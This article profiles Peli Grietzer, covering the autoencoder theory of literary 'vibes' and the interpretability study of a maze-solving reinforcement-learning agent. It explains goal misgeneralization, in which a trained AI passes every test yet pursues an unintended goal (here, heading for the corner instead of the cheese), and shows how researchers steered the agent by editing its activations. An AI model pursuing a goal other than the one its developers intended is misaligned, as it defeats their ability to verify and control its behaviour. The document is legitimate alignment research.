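# Peli Grietzer: From Literary Theory to AI Alignment Research

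## From comparative literature to AI alignment research

Peli Grietzer is a literary theorist and a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions and values. Grietzer earned a doctorate in comparative literature at Harvard with a dissertation that uses neural networks to explain mood and style in literature. In the winter of 2022–23, Grietzer moved into alignment research through a training programme in Berkeley, California, and joined a small team there that studied a maze-solving AI. The team found the internal numbers that track the location of the AI's target and redirected the AI by editing those numbers. In later writings, Grietzer argues for building AI agents around practices and virtues instead of goals. On Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, Grietzer describes the resulting position as "in between AI alignment, analytic philosophy,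 and the humanities".

### The Harvard doctorate

Grietzer wrote the dissertation in Harvard's comparative literature department, in collaboration with the Einstein Institute of Mathematics at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. On a personal website, Grietzer names three people who worked with the project: the poet and critic Stephanie Burt and the literary scholar William Flesch on the literature, and Tomer Schlank on the mathematics. Schlank seems to have played a large part, since the critic Nora N. Khan names only Schlank as the adviser in *The Research Partner*, an article for the art and technology magazine HOLO.

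Grietzer's dissertation, *Ambient Meaning* (2018), defends the Romantic idea that a work of literature can convey an understanding of the world too complex to paraphrase. Its mathematics comes from the theory of neural networks.

A neural network is a large mathematical function that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image, into another, such as a set of guesses about what the image shows. It does this in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable coefficients (the network's weights, or parameters), adds up the results and applies a simple further step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The weights start out random. A training procedure then runs the network on many examples, scores each output, works out whether a slightly higher or lower value for each weight would have improved the score, and adjusts the weight in that direction.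 After enough repetitions the network usually performs the task well, but its makers have no explanation of how the weights produce that performance. Grietzer's dissertation centres on the autoencoder, a kind of network that learns to compress its inputs into a short code and to rebuild them from that code.

Grietzer's dissertation is best dated to 2018, the year listed on PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. Some sources point to 2017, the year of the first publication drawn from it, "A Theory of Vibe". Khan reports that this essay, in the journal Glass Bead, consists of excerpts from the dissertation. The French version, Grietzer (2017), in *Théorie de la « vibe »*, has the same date. The defence may well have taken place in 2017 too. A contributor's note at Glass Bead says Grietzer "recently finished" the PhD, and a nearly identical note at The New Centre, an online school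 for philosophy and the arts, says "recently defended", but neither note is dated.

### Writing and editing, 2017 to 2021

For the next few years Grietzer worked mostly among artists, critics and experimental writers. According to both of those notes, Grietzer contributed to Gauss PDF, a collective for "ambient/archival literature", and was making a feature film with the video artist Tzion Hazan.

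"A Theory of Vibe" found readers among people who write about art and computing, including Khan. She read the essay in 2017 and first spoke with Grietzer that year, on a group call with editors and contributors to the same issue of Glass Bead. In April 2020 the two appeared together at a Los Angeles event on machine learning, part of a series on the politics and aesthetics of algorithms that the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) supported.

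Khan then became editorial lead of the 2021 HOLO Annual. Each issue's guest editor picks a "research partner", an outside specialist who argues with the editor as the issue develops, and Khan picked Grietzer. She wanted somebody from outside the usual critical conversation about technology, which she thought tended to be insular. Grietzer's job was to discuss each of the issue's four prompts with her, on themes such as prediction and the explainability of algorithms. It also included cutting drafts and finding people to bring in, including computational linguists and philosophers. The two also did a close reading of Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI*. At the time, Grietzer was expanding the dissertation into a book with the working title *Big Mood: A Transcendental-Computational Essay on Art*.

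Up to this point Grietzer had used neural networks as a source of ideas about art, but in the alignment work that followed, the object of study was a network itself.

### Alignment, reinforcement learning and shards

Developers mostly align AI systems by training them on expert demonstrations or on people's preferences between outputs, and then testing how they behave on a range of inputs. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) points out that a system can look well aligned in every test and still competently pursue an unintended goal once people put it to use. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a trained agent keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

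The problem shows up clearly in reinforcement learning, where an agent receives observations, takes actions, and occasionally receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights to make the actions that preceded the reward more likely. In the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied, the reward was +10 each time a simulated mouse reached a piece of cheese, but during training the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right corner of the maze. A mouse would have collected plenty of reward by heading for either the cheese or the top right, so the reward alone does not show which behavior the training produced.

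Shard theory, a hypothesis that the alignment researcher Alex Turner has championed, proposes that training leaves an agent with many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, and that each grows stronger or weaker with the context. The mouse could have one shard that pulls it toward nearby cheese and another that pulls it toward the corner, and its route through a given maze would depend on which is stronger at the fork. This matters for safety because it changes what a researcher should look for inside a network. A researcher who assumes that the agent has a single goal, possibly the wrong one, will try to find out what that goal is. If Turner is right, there may be no single goal, and it would be more useful to find the various influences and learn when each one takes over.

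### SERI MATS, winter 2022–23

Grietzer came to this work through SERI MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with established researchers. SERI is the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which ran the programme with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and MATS stands for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. The programme later became independent and shortened its name to MATS.

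Grietzer belonged to the third SERI MATS cohort, in winter 2022–23. According to the call for applications, the cohort began with six weeks of part-time online training from 7 November 2022. Selected scholars then spent 3 January to 24 February 2023 in Berkeley, working 40 hours a week on a research project, with a possible two-month extension. A mentor met each scholar for an hour or two a week and at first chose the direction of the research. The programme also included seminars and workshops. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, offered stipends of $6,000 for the training and $16,000 for the Berkeley phase.

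According to the call, the ideal applicant had technical research experience in a field such as computer science, mathematics, physics or neuroscience, preferably at postgraduate level. A doctorate in comparative literature is an odd fit for that list, even with a mathematician as adviser, but the organisers encouraged people who met only some of the criteria to apply. According to MATS, 58 fellows and 17 mentors took part. Others in the cohort later founded research organisations, including Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, and Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus.

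The programme ran in streams, one for each research agenda, and Grietzer was in Turner's. The group around the stream, Team Shard, already existed before it. In August 2022 *Team Shard Status Report* described the group as "a nebulous alignment research collective" that was formally under a different mentor, John Wentworth. By the winter Turner was a mentor too, and the scholars had two main projects. Grietzer and Ulisse Mini worked on the maze network. Mini also worked with Lisa Thiergart and David Udell on language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that project produced a method for changing a model's output by adding numbers to its internal activations while it runs. The maze team used a closely related method. MATS lists 475 citations for the language-model paper and 22 for the maze paper. Turner and Cloud, who later ran the stream together, put the language-model method first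 among the stream's achievements.

### The maze team

Turner proposed and supervised the project. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for their own research on goal misgeneralization.

The team published in stages, beginning with four posts on the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers in the field share and discuss their work. Turner, who writes there as TurnTrout, collected the posts in a series, *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network* (TurnTrout, 2023). In the first post, the team invited readers to write down their predictions before seeing any results. The second gave the main findings, and the third described a way to push the mouse toward the top-right corner. The fourth, with Grietzer as first author, was a statistical analysis of when the mouse goes for the cheese. Only Turner and Grietzer are credited on all four. Mini co-wrote the first two, Udell and Monte MacDiarmid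 the second, and Thiergart the third.

The formal paper followed in October 2023, with six authors, the first four of whom (Mini, Grietzer, Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek) share equal credit. Mini and colleagues also list each author's contributions. Grietzer worked on the behavioural statistics, data visualisation and analysis, and contributed some of the hypotheses. The analysis included locating "channel 55", a grid of numbers about halfway through the network that has high values where the cheese is and that became the team's main means of steering the mouse. Mini wrote code, built the tools for editing mazes and devised the arrow diagrams that show which way the mouse tends to go from each square. Sharma wrote most of the paper. Meek ran further analyses and made figures, while MacDiarmid looked after the code infrastructure and gave advice. Turner suggested several of the interventions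 on the network, wrote code and helped with the text. Thiergart, who is not an author, helped organise the project and commented on a draft. She later became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field.

So the question and the theory behind it were Turner's, and Grietzer's contribution was largely empirical. The argument in the later essays on virtue and practice is Grietzer's own.

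### Since the maze paper

Those essays move from what one small network had learned to what an AI agent should be like. A related project on Manifund, "Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics", has raised $20,000 in two donations.

Grietzer has also continued the literary work. In December 2024, Grietzer spoke at the Chaos Communication Congress, the annual gathering of Germany's Chaos Computer Club (CCC). CCC's *Peli Grietzer* page describes a talk on vibes and autoencoders, the subject of the dissertation, and lists the speaker as a researcher in machine learning, philosophy and literary studies. The podcast New Models (2026) covered the same theory for a general audience in *Scholar Peli Grietzer updates his 2017 "Theory of Vibe"*. Grietzer also writes a newsletter called Second Balcony.

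The book is still in progress. Grietzer now describes it as a nonfiction adaptation of the research for general readers. It presumably grew out of *Big Mood*, though a "transcendental-computational essay" sounds like a different sort of book. The universities of Cambridge, London, Milan and Toronto have recently invited Grietzer to speak, as have UCLA, Johns Hopkins and Rensselaer Polytechnic.

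## Autoencoders as a model of mood and style in literature

Grietzer models mood and style in literature with the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs. Grietzer thinks that what the network learns resembles what readers pick up when they get the feel of a book. The dissertation, *Ambient Meaning*, develops the idea at length, and the 2017 Glass Bead essay "A Theory of Vibe" condenses it into twenty-two numbered paragraphs.

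### How an autoencoder learns

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder, f, turns an object x into a code f(x), and the decoder, g, turns the code back into an object of the original kind, g(f(x)). A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, while its code might have only thirty numbers. The code appears in a narrow layer called the bottleneck. Moving the code in one direction often changes the rebuilt image in one respect. *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces* (2025) gives the example of a direction that separates colour images from black-and-white ones.

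Training compares each object x with its copy, g(f(x)). The usual measure is the reconstruction error, ‖x − g(f(x))‖², which is the sum of the squared differences between their pixels. Training adjusts the weights of the encoder f and the decoder g together to reduce the total error over a collection of objects, without using any description of what the objects have in common.

If the code were as long as the object, the network could reach zero error by passing every number straight through, without learning anything about the collection. A short code prevents this because many possible photographs have to share each code, and the decoder can turn a code into only one photograph. The network will therefore copy most conceivable images badly, and training can lower the total error only by improving the copies of images like those in the collection. If the collection consists of faces, one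 of Grietzer's examples, a code of thirty numbers works best when it leaves out whatever all faces share. The decoder's weights then store the general layout, with two eyes above a nose, and the code records only how each face differs from others. Random static has no common layout, so the copies would stay poor however long the training went on.

As a small example with invented numbers, suppose the objects are points on a plane, x and y are now a point's two coordinates, and the code is a single number. Every point in the collection lies close to the line y = 2x. A linear autoencoder trained on these points will learn something like the encoder f(x, y) = (x + 2y)/5 and the decoder g(t) = (t, 2t). The point (3, 6) gets the code (3 + 12)/5 = 3, which the decoder turns back into (3, 6) with no error. The point (4, 3) gets the code (4 + 6)/5 = 2, which the decoder turns into (2, 4), with a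 squared error of (4 − 2)² + (3 − 4)² = 5. This decoder can only produce points on the line, and (2, 4) is the one nearest to (4, 3).

Grietzer calls the set of objects that a trained autoencoder copies with zero error its canon. In the illustration, the canon is the whole line, so it includes (3, 6) but not (4, 3). The canon differs from the training collection because most points on the line were never in the collection, and some members of the collection are not exactly on the line. The autoencoder returns one such member, (2, 4.1), moved slightly onto the line as (2.04, 4.08). Grietzer therefore describes a canon as an idealised version of the things the network trained on.

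### Canons and vibes

For a network trained on images, the canon is a curved surface with about as many dimensions as the code has numbers. In *Peli's Vibes part 2* (2017), on the blog The Liberated Mathematician, a mathematician friend of Grietzer's compares this surface to a sheet of paper bending through space and notes that it has its own measure of distance. Two cities are closer together by a tunnel through the Earth than by any route over the ground. Likewise, two images can be close pixel by pixel but far apart along the canon, where distance reflects the differences the network has learned to detect. The blog gives the example of a code that scores objects from 0 to 9 on redness, brightness and gothness, though the dimensions of a real code are seldom so easy to name. In this example, (0, 4.5, 9) stands for something not at all red, middling in brightness and extremely goth.

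The encoder uses those scores to describe an object that already exists, while the decoder uses them as instructions for building one, such as how much goth to put in. Grietzer's definition of a vibe depends on this double use. In an interview that Khan quotes, Grietzer calls a vibe "a logically interdependent triplet" made up of a worldview, a method of mimesis (a way of imitating things) and a canon of privileged objects. The worldview corresponds to the encoder, the method of mimesis to the encoder and decoder working together, and the canon to the surface. A vibe is therefore both a set of things and a way of perceiving things, and Grietzer holds that you can work out either from the other. In the illustration, if you have the line, you can find the copy of any point by looking for the nearest place on the line. You cannot recover the exact codes, because the decoder g(t) = (10t, 20t)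 produces the same line with codes a tenth the size. This may be one reason Grietzer says only that the two are "roughly" equivalent.

The everyday model for this is a blog that the musician Ezra Koenig kept in 2005–06 to catalogue vibes. Koenig's "rain/grey/British vibe" included a shop selling wellington boots, the television version of *Brideshead Revisited* and late-1990s Radiohead. The items have no single ingredient in common, yet somebody who gets the vibe could add an item or reject one. Grietzer thinks part of a literary work's meaning is of this kind. Part of the meaning of Dante's *Inferno* is whatever makes every soul, demon and machine in it a good fit for Dante's hell. In Beckett's *Waiting for Godot*, it is whatever limits Vladimir and Estragon to a small set of things to say and do, nearly all of which occur in the play.

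Grietzer describes the objects in a canon as "individually complex but collectively simple" and makes the phrase precise with Kolmogorov complexity, which information theory defines as the length of the shortest description that fully specifies an object in a given language. Describing an object by its code requires first describing the decoder, which may take a lot of space, but the same decoder description then works for every other object. For example, one point on the line y = 2x takes two numbers, whether given as a pair of coordinates or as a slope and a code, but a thousand points take 2,000 numbers as coordinates and only 1,001 as a slope and codes. Grietzer's prime example is the "64k intro", a genre of computer art in which programmers fit a lush animated world into 64 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the usual memory, by generating everything from architecture to textures from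 a few related patterns.

### How a work conveys a vibe

Grietzer also wants to explain how a book full of invented things can teach readers about the real world. Grietzer proposes that the tight vibe of a work can represent a looser one outside it. The points near the line y = 2x only roughly follow the relation that the line follows exactly. In the same way, a work with a strong style would show in pure form a relation that holds only loosely in some part of life.

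Kafka is the main example. Grietzer suggests that readers of Kafka come to notice something Kafkaesque in going to the bank, being broken up with, getting lost in a foreign city or facing a police interrogation. This is partly because Kafka's fiction, which strictly follows its own rules of construction, produces surprisingly good likenesses of all these experiences. Readers then have a concept that groups the experiences together, and sometimes the language gains a word for such a concept, as it did with "Pinteresque" and "Borgesian".

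Grietzer uses "ambient meaning" for what a work conveys through its mood or style as a whole. The dissertation treats it as one kind of "aesthetic meaning", its term for the understanding that the Romantics credited to art. Grietzer explains why ambient meaning is hard to paraphrase by comparing two ways to share a trained autoencoder. You could list all its weights, but no person could make sense of the list. You could also hand over some objects from its canon and let another network train on them. Grietzer thinks people share their sense of a vibe in the second way, by constructing a set of idealised things, and that the idea is then almost impossible to separate from the things. As The Liberated Mathematician explains, a reader on this account is like an untrained autoencoder learning from samples of somebody else's canon.

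This kind of inexpressibility is weaker than the Romantic kind, and more believable. A complete description exists, but it is useless to a human being. Inexpressibility also comes in degrees, because how much a vibe resists paraphrase depends on how complicated its structure is. The canon in the illustration doesn't need a poem, since "y is twice x" is enough to convey it. An autoencoder can learn both simple and complicated structures.

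### Modernism and structures of feeling

The Romantic theory of the symbol, for which Grietzer quotes Goethe and Yeats, holds that one particular thing can reveal an idea that words could never fully express. Grietzer replaces the single symbol with a collection. On this view, an abstract idea can simply be the likeness among a set of concrete things, which don't point to any higher realm. Grietzer compares this to the philosopher David Lewis's proposal that universals, such as redness, are just natural classes of objects.

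Grietzer finds the same shift in Modernist poetry. Coleridge saw the imagination as connecting things upward to ideas, whereas William Carlos Williams, whose motto was "no ideas but in things", saw it as connecting things sideways to make a world. Pound, Eliot and above all Gertrude Stein grouped objects in unfamiliar ways, and on Grietzer's theory a new grouping directly presents a new idea. Part of the meaning of Stein's *Tender Buttons* would be the set of everything that could have gone into it. According to a contributor's note at Glass Bead, the dissertation sets out to deduce "something like Modernist poetic practice" from its account of mood. The theory fits Modernism well, but it applies equally well to Dante, and the abstract of *Ambient Meaning* says only that ambient meaning "may have a special resonance" with Modernist and avant-garde writing.

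The dissertation also addresses critics who read literature for its politics. Raymond Williams used the phrase "structure of feeling" for the sense of life that people in a period share before anyone has turned it into a doctrine. Sianne Ngai argues in *Ugly Feelings* that the tone of a work can represent an ideology. Grietzer restates both ideas in terms of autoencoders. An encoder with few dimensions gives some different inputs the same code. In the illustration, (4, 3), (2, 4) and (0, 5) all get the code 2. An older style of suspicious criticism looked for what a text's way of seeing leaves out, much as one might study an autoencoder through its errors. Grietzer argues that the objects an autoencoder copies perfectly carry the same information as its errors, so a critic can also study an ideology through its tone, the common character of the things it handles best. Grietzer also says that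 the structure that makes scattered experience cohere as a world marginalises whatever does not fit.

### From networks to readers

The mathematics is sound as applied to networks. A short code limits what a decoder can produce, and training moves the possible outputs toward the collection. In a fully trained linear autoencoder, the canon consists of everything the decoder can produce, and the network maps each object to the nearest member of the canon. For deeper networks both statements are approximations, because training tests the encoder only on the collection, and the encoder may mishandle some of the decoder's possible outputs.

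Grietzer also writes that a small sample of a canon is enough to replicate the autoencoder. This holds only if the second network starts out biased toward the same kinds of shape as the first, a condition the essay does not spell out. Similarly, two points determine a line only for someone who already knows that it is a line, because any number of curves pass through the same two points. Human readers may well be similar enough to meet the condition, but that would be a fact about psychology.

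The step from networks to readers is an analogy, and Grietzer presents it as one in the 2017 essay, asking readers to "suppose" that part of what a person grasps in a style is comparable to an autoencoder's formulae. The Liberated Mathematician claims the theory gives "more than an analogy", a formal basis for the relationship between a work and its author's worldview. That seems too strong, because the formal results carry over only if a novel's imagined world is a sample from some canon and the relevant part of life lies close to that canon. Anyone can check this for a network by computing the error, but the 2017 essay offers no way to compute the error between a scene in Kafka and an actual police interrogation. Its autoencoder, Hal, is hypothetical, and Grietzer does not train one on any literary work there.

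The missing measurement matters because an autoencoder returns something from its repertoire for any input. The one in the illustration makes a small correction to (2, 4.1), but it also turns (4, 3) into (2, 4), and only the size of the error distinguishes a good likeness from a forced one. Similarly, a reader steeped in Kafka might find something Kafkaesque in any visit to the bank. Under Grietzer's theory, that is an insight about banks only if the likeness is close, and at present only the reader can judge whether it is.

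### Robin James on vibe and style

In *Is a vibe the same thing as a style?* (It's Her Factory, 2021), the philosopher Robin James agrees with Grietzer that algorithms perceive vibes but denies that a vibe is a style. For James, a style groups works by the features they contain, such as a rock song's guitars, drums, and verses and choruses, while a vibe groups things by how their parts line up, whatever the parts are. James's best example is "liminal space", an internet label for places that feel empty and weird, such as an office hallway, a loading dock or a hotel atrium at night. The hallway has ceiling tiles and low-pile carpet, and the dock has concrete and a faint smell of rotting trash, but they share an arrangement in which nothing moves and the objects draw attention to the emptiness. Similarly, Spotify's "80s Chill" playlist groups toned-down songs by Madonna, Ryuichi Sakamoto and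 The Neville Brothers, who otherwise have little in common.

The 2017 essay already contains much of an answer. In it, objects share a style when a small set of building principles can generate them all, not when they contain the same ingredients. Kafka's style covers a bank and a break-up, which differ at least as much as a hallway and a loading dock. Grietzer also says that readers first sense how things in a work vary and only then feel its unity. In Georg Büchner's story "Lenz", the places and Lenz's state of mind change, and each change makes the constant mood clearer. This account is close to what James means by a vibe. Much of the disagreement is about the word "style", which James uses for something like genre.

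James's examples are still difficult for an autoencoder. Photographs of a hallway and a loading dock have little in common pixel by pixel, and a network with a short code would probably reproduce such a mixed collection badly. It would do better if its inputs already described the scenes in terms of movement, emptiness and attention, but then whoever chose those terms would already have largely identified the vibe. James cites the anthropologist Nick Seaver's research on recommendation systems, but this does not settle the matter for autoencoders, because recommendation systems compare songs as directions in a mathematical space and do not have to reconstruct them.

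### Later versions of the theory

In later statements, Grietzer keeps the autoencoder and makes larger claims for it. Grietzer's 2023 essay for the magazine Aeon, which also appears as RealClearBooks' *Why Poetry Is a Variety of Mathematical Experience* (2023), takes up the Romantic idea that art can express the conditions that make everyday sense and experience possible. It argues that the new mathematics of pattern and mind makes this idea "literally plausible".

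*Feelings of Structure in Life, Art, and Neural Nets* (Grietzer, 2024), a talk given at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2024, emphasizes experience and reverses Williams's phrase. Grietzer uses "feeling of structure" to mean our experience of the inner logic of a situation as a tone or mood, and says that people use such feelings to find their way through life as well as books. The talk traces two lines of descent from Kant's doctrine of the productive imagination, one to the Romantic poets and literary theory and the other to information theory and machine learning. Grietzer concludes that the study of poetry and the science of neural networks have partly the same subject matter. A shared origin would make the analogy less of a coincidence, but two fields that inherited a question from Kant could still answer it in unrelated ways.

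The abstract of the talk still calls the link to autoencoders a "technical analogy". But it also says that the vibe of a work can model the "causal-material structure" of a lifeworld, and an autoencoder is an awkward model for that because it learns which features occur together, not what causes what. Data on the line y = 2x looks the same whether x causes y, y causes x or something else causes both. Readers might likewise learn from a style to notice that certain things go together in a bureaucracy without learning why.

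The most recent restatement is "Theory of a Vibe '25", which Grietzer discussed on New Models in 2026. The podcast's description is bolder than the talk's and says that vibes "exist as empirical objects in mathematical space". This is true of a trained autoencoder, because its canon is a definite set of points that anyone with the weights can explore. For the claim to be true of Kafka, there would have to be a network, trained on some agreed description of his fiction, whose canon readers recognised as Kafkaesque.

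## How the maze-solving network was interpreted and steered

Langosco and colleagues trained the maze network with the cheese always in the top-right 5×5 area, until the mouse reached it in nearly every episode. When the cheese is outside that area, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. In a few mazes it reaches neither. A network that had learned the wrong goal would go to the corner every time, so the mixed behaviour needs another explanation.

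Langosco and colleagues trained fifteen networks, with training regions that ranged from the single top-right square to a 15×15 block. The network with the smallest region never diverts the mouse toward the cheese, and those with larger regions find the cheese more often. Even the 15×15 network sometimes takes the mouse to the corner instead. The team mainly studied the 5×5 network.

### From image to action

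A policy network takes in an agent's observation and gives a probability for each possible action. Here the observation is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the whole maze, and the actions are moving in one of four directions or standing still. The network has no memory, so it repeats the whole calculation at every step.

The network has about 3.5 million weights and fifteen convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across an image and records how strongly each patch matches them. The results form new grids called channels, whose values are called activations. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training. The team focused on a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels of 16×16 activations, or 32,768 in total. Each position in a channel corresponds roughly to a place in the maze, so a person can read the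 channel as a map.

The team members recorded their own predictions during the project, and TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, asked readers for theirs. One reader gave an 80% chance that the network had a single goal, while another gave a single goal 0.5% and something stranger than one goal or several 99%. TurnTrout also asked how likely it was that the team could send the mouse to a range of places, in at least three quarters of mazes, by editing no more than 0.01% of the activations, or about three of the 32,768 in the middle layer. The answers ranged from 1% to 40%.

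### When the mouse goes for the cheese

Grietzer looked for features of a maze that predict where the mouse will go. Out of 10,000 random mazes, the analysis kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a fork, so the mouse has to choose. The mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each destination. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would give that accuracy.

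The method was logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Mini and colleagues report that six of eleven features beat the 71.4% baseline individually, the best with 77.5%. Three of the six kept the same sign however Grietzer split the data or combined the features:

| Feature | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
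|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Number of steps from the fork to the cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

Together, the three distances predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse gets the cheese, with nearly two fifths fewer errors than the baseline. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to get the cheese when the distances are greater.

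The last feature, straight-line distance, is the most interesting for theory. The mouse cannot walk through walls, so an agent that weighed rewards only by how soon it could collect them would count steps and ignore straight-line distance. Before the project began, Turner had used shard theory to predict that cheese that merely looks close would attract the mouse somewhat more. This effect is also the least certain of the three. Step distance and straight-line distance from the fork have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs Grietzer lost no accuracy by leaving straight-line distance out. Across thirteen of the networks, the coefficients for the other two features were always negative, but the coefficient for straight-line distance was zero in three networks and positive in one.

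The evidence for the number of steps is stronger, because the team also tested it by experiment. When they redrew mazes by hand to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances, the mouse became less likely to turn toward it. Grietzer also corrected a result from the team's first regression, which had given the fork's distance from the top-right region a coefficient whose sign made no sense to them. After a reader warned about correlated features, Grietzer concluded that this coefficient was a statistical artefact.

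Grietzer thought the results favoured shards over a single fixed goal, since the pull of the cheese varies with its surroundings. But Grietzer also described a rival explanation, in which an agent without shards gains some value on every turn for being near the top right and a fixed amount for the cheese, prefers value sooner, and has not learned that the cheese ends the game. That agent would also show the two best-supported effects. The team doubted that such a model would predict the mouse's choices well, but did not test it.

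### The cheese vector

Turner's first idea for changing the mouse's behaviour was to find out what the cheese adds to the activations and take it away. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at the starting square both times. The difference between the two sets of activations is the cheese vector:

v = A(with cheese) − A(without cheese)

Then, as the mouse moves through the maze, the network runs normally as far as the middle layer. The team replaces that layer's activations A with A + αv, and the remaining layers finish the calculation. An α of −1 subtracts the vector, and an α of +1 adds it. Changing activations while leaving the weights alone is called activation steering.

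Suppose, using invented numbers, that the layer has only three activations. At the starting square they are (4, 1, 2) with cheese and (1, 1, 3) without it, so v = (3, 0, −1). Subtracting v there gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, but it may not do so at other squares. A few steps later the activations are (5, 2, 2), and subtracting v gives (2, 2, 3). If the activations at that square would have been (2, 2, 4) without cheese, the method depends on (2, 2, 3) being close enough to that.

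In 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went toward the top right instead. Random numbers of a similar size made its movements incoherent, so the effect did not come just from disturbing the network. But adding the cheese vector did almost nothing, which would be odd if it stood for a general desire for cheese.

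Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hides the cheese at one location. Adding it would then have no effect because the network already detects the cheese well. If so, a vector from one maze should work in another only if the cheese is in nearly the same place. The team found that the vector often transferred when the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector also produced the same behaviour as removing the cheese, though in others the match was imperfect. The edit therefore seems to have worked mainly by stopping the network from detecting the cheese.

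### The top-right vector

Somebody on the team objected that if the method were so powerful, there ought to be more than one such vector. Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze has an open path to the extreme corner. Turner, in *Maze-solving agents*, used this to construct a second vector by editing a maze to open such a path, running the network on both versions and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one. The first attempt worked, though Turner had given it a 30% chance.

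Adding the top-right vector makes the mouse more likely to go to the top-right corner. This often works even when the vector comes from a different maze. Subtracting the vector has little effect, and Turner could not explain why. Adding a larger multiple of it sometimes strengthens the effect, but beyond some point the mouse no longer moves coherently.

The team also subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, and the mouse skipped the cheese and went to the extreme corner. This surprised them because the later layers are far from linear and training had never included altered activations. The evidence that the edits can be combined comes from a set of example mazes, so it does not show how often they work together.

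A reader proposed that the top-right vector, too, changes what the network perceives. The vector comes from a maze with an open path to the corner, so adding it may make the network treat other mazes as if they had one. An agent with an unchanged preference for going up and right would then head for the corner. This explanation fits the way Turner made the vector at least as well as an increased desire for the corner does.

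Turner also tried the cheese vector on Langosco and colleagues' other networks and found that it worked on all those that ever went out of their way for cheese, although the result for the 2×2 network was ambiguous.

### Channel 55 and ten others

Both vectors alter thousands of activations at once. To narrow down which ones matter, Grietzer examined the channels the cheese vector affects and picked out channel 55, which is positive at the cheese and negative elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes slightly but reliably weakened the network's tendency to go to the cheese, with no other visible effect. Grietzer and Turner then inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven, including channel 55, that track the cheese.

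To check that these channels mainly carry the cheese's location, the team replaced the channels' activations with activations from a different maze. The mouse should then behave as though the cheese had moved if its location differs between the two mazes, and the swap should hardly matter otherwise. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese locations differed and 11% of the time when they matched, so the channels also carry some other information that affects the mouse's choices.

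A second measure gave weaker support. Averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes, the swap changed the action probabilities by 1.26% for random cheese locations and 0.88% for matching ones. Swapping eleven randomly chosen channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The team had expected the figure for matching locations to be lower. They suggested that they had picked unusually influential channels, and that averaging over every square hides large changes at a few important squares.

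Turner guessed that moving the positive values in channel 55 would move the mouse. The team set the single activation corresponding to a chosen square to +5.5, about nine times the channel's usual value at the cheese. The mouse often went to that square and ignored the real cheese.

Mini and colleagues later measured this more carefully in mazes without cheese. For each target square, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the direct route, so that long and short routes would be comparable. In 13×13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. Editing seven of the more effective channels gave results in between.

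These figures do not measure the share of mice that arrive. If each step of a ten-step route had a 0.647 probability of being correct, the mouse would complete the route without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, or about 2.6% if the probability were 0.695. A mouse can recover from a wrong move, so it will arrive more often than that, but the scores are still far from full control.

Squares far from the usual route to the top-right corner are harder to reach. With the seven-channel edit, the score falls from about 0.9 for targets on that route to below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away. The behavioural statistics suggest that this happens because the edit imitates cheese, and real cheese has less influence when it is far from the top right. False cheese in the bottom-right corner therefore has to overcome the same tendency to take the usual route. One team member roughly guessed that edits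 to about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top-left corner and 14% of the time for the bottom-right. Retargeting still raised the score at every distance, compared with the unedited network.

### Does the network represent a goal?

The paper concludes that the network's goal representations are "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". The evidence for redundancy is good, since several channels carry the location of the cheese. Other mechanisms must also be involved, because moving the real cheese to a square attracted the mouse more strongly than editing all eleven channels did. The representations are retargetable within the limits described above, but it is doubtful whether "goal" is the right word for what they represent.

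A reader of the first results by Mini and colleagues asked why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation when it might just encode a belief about where the cheese is. A hungry person who is persuaded that the restaurant has moved will walk somewhere else but be just as hungry. The team replied that channels such as 42 and 88 seem to start separate computations, each of which encourages cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. They also argued that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that do not look like motivation individually.

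That reply makes sense as a definition, but the experiments mostly changed where the network registers cheese. The team had not worked out how the later layers turn the channels into a choice between cheese and corner. In 2024, *Exploring shard-like behavior* reported that every layer of the network encodes the presence of cheese, but this affects the mouse's behaviour only in some parts of the maze. Finding information about a target therefore does not suffice to show what an agent will do with it.

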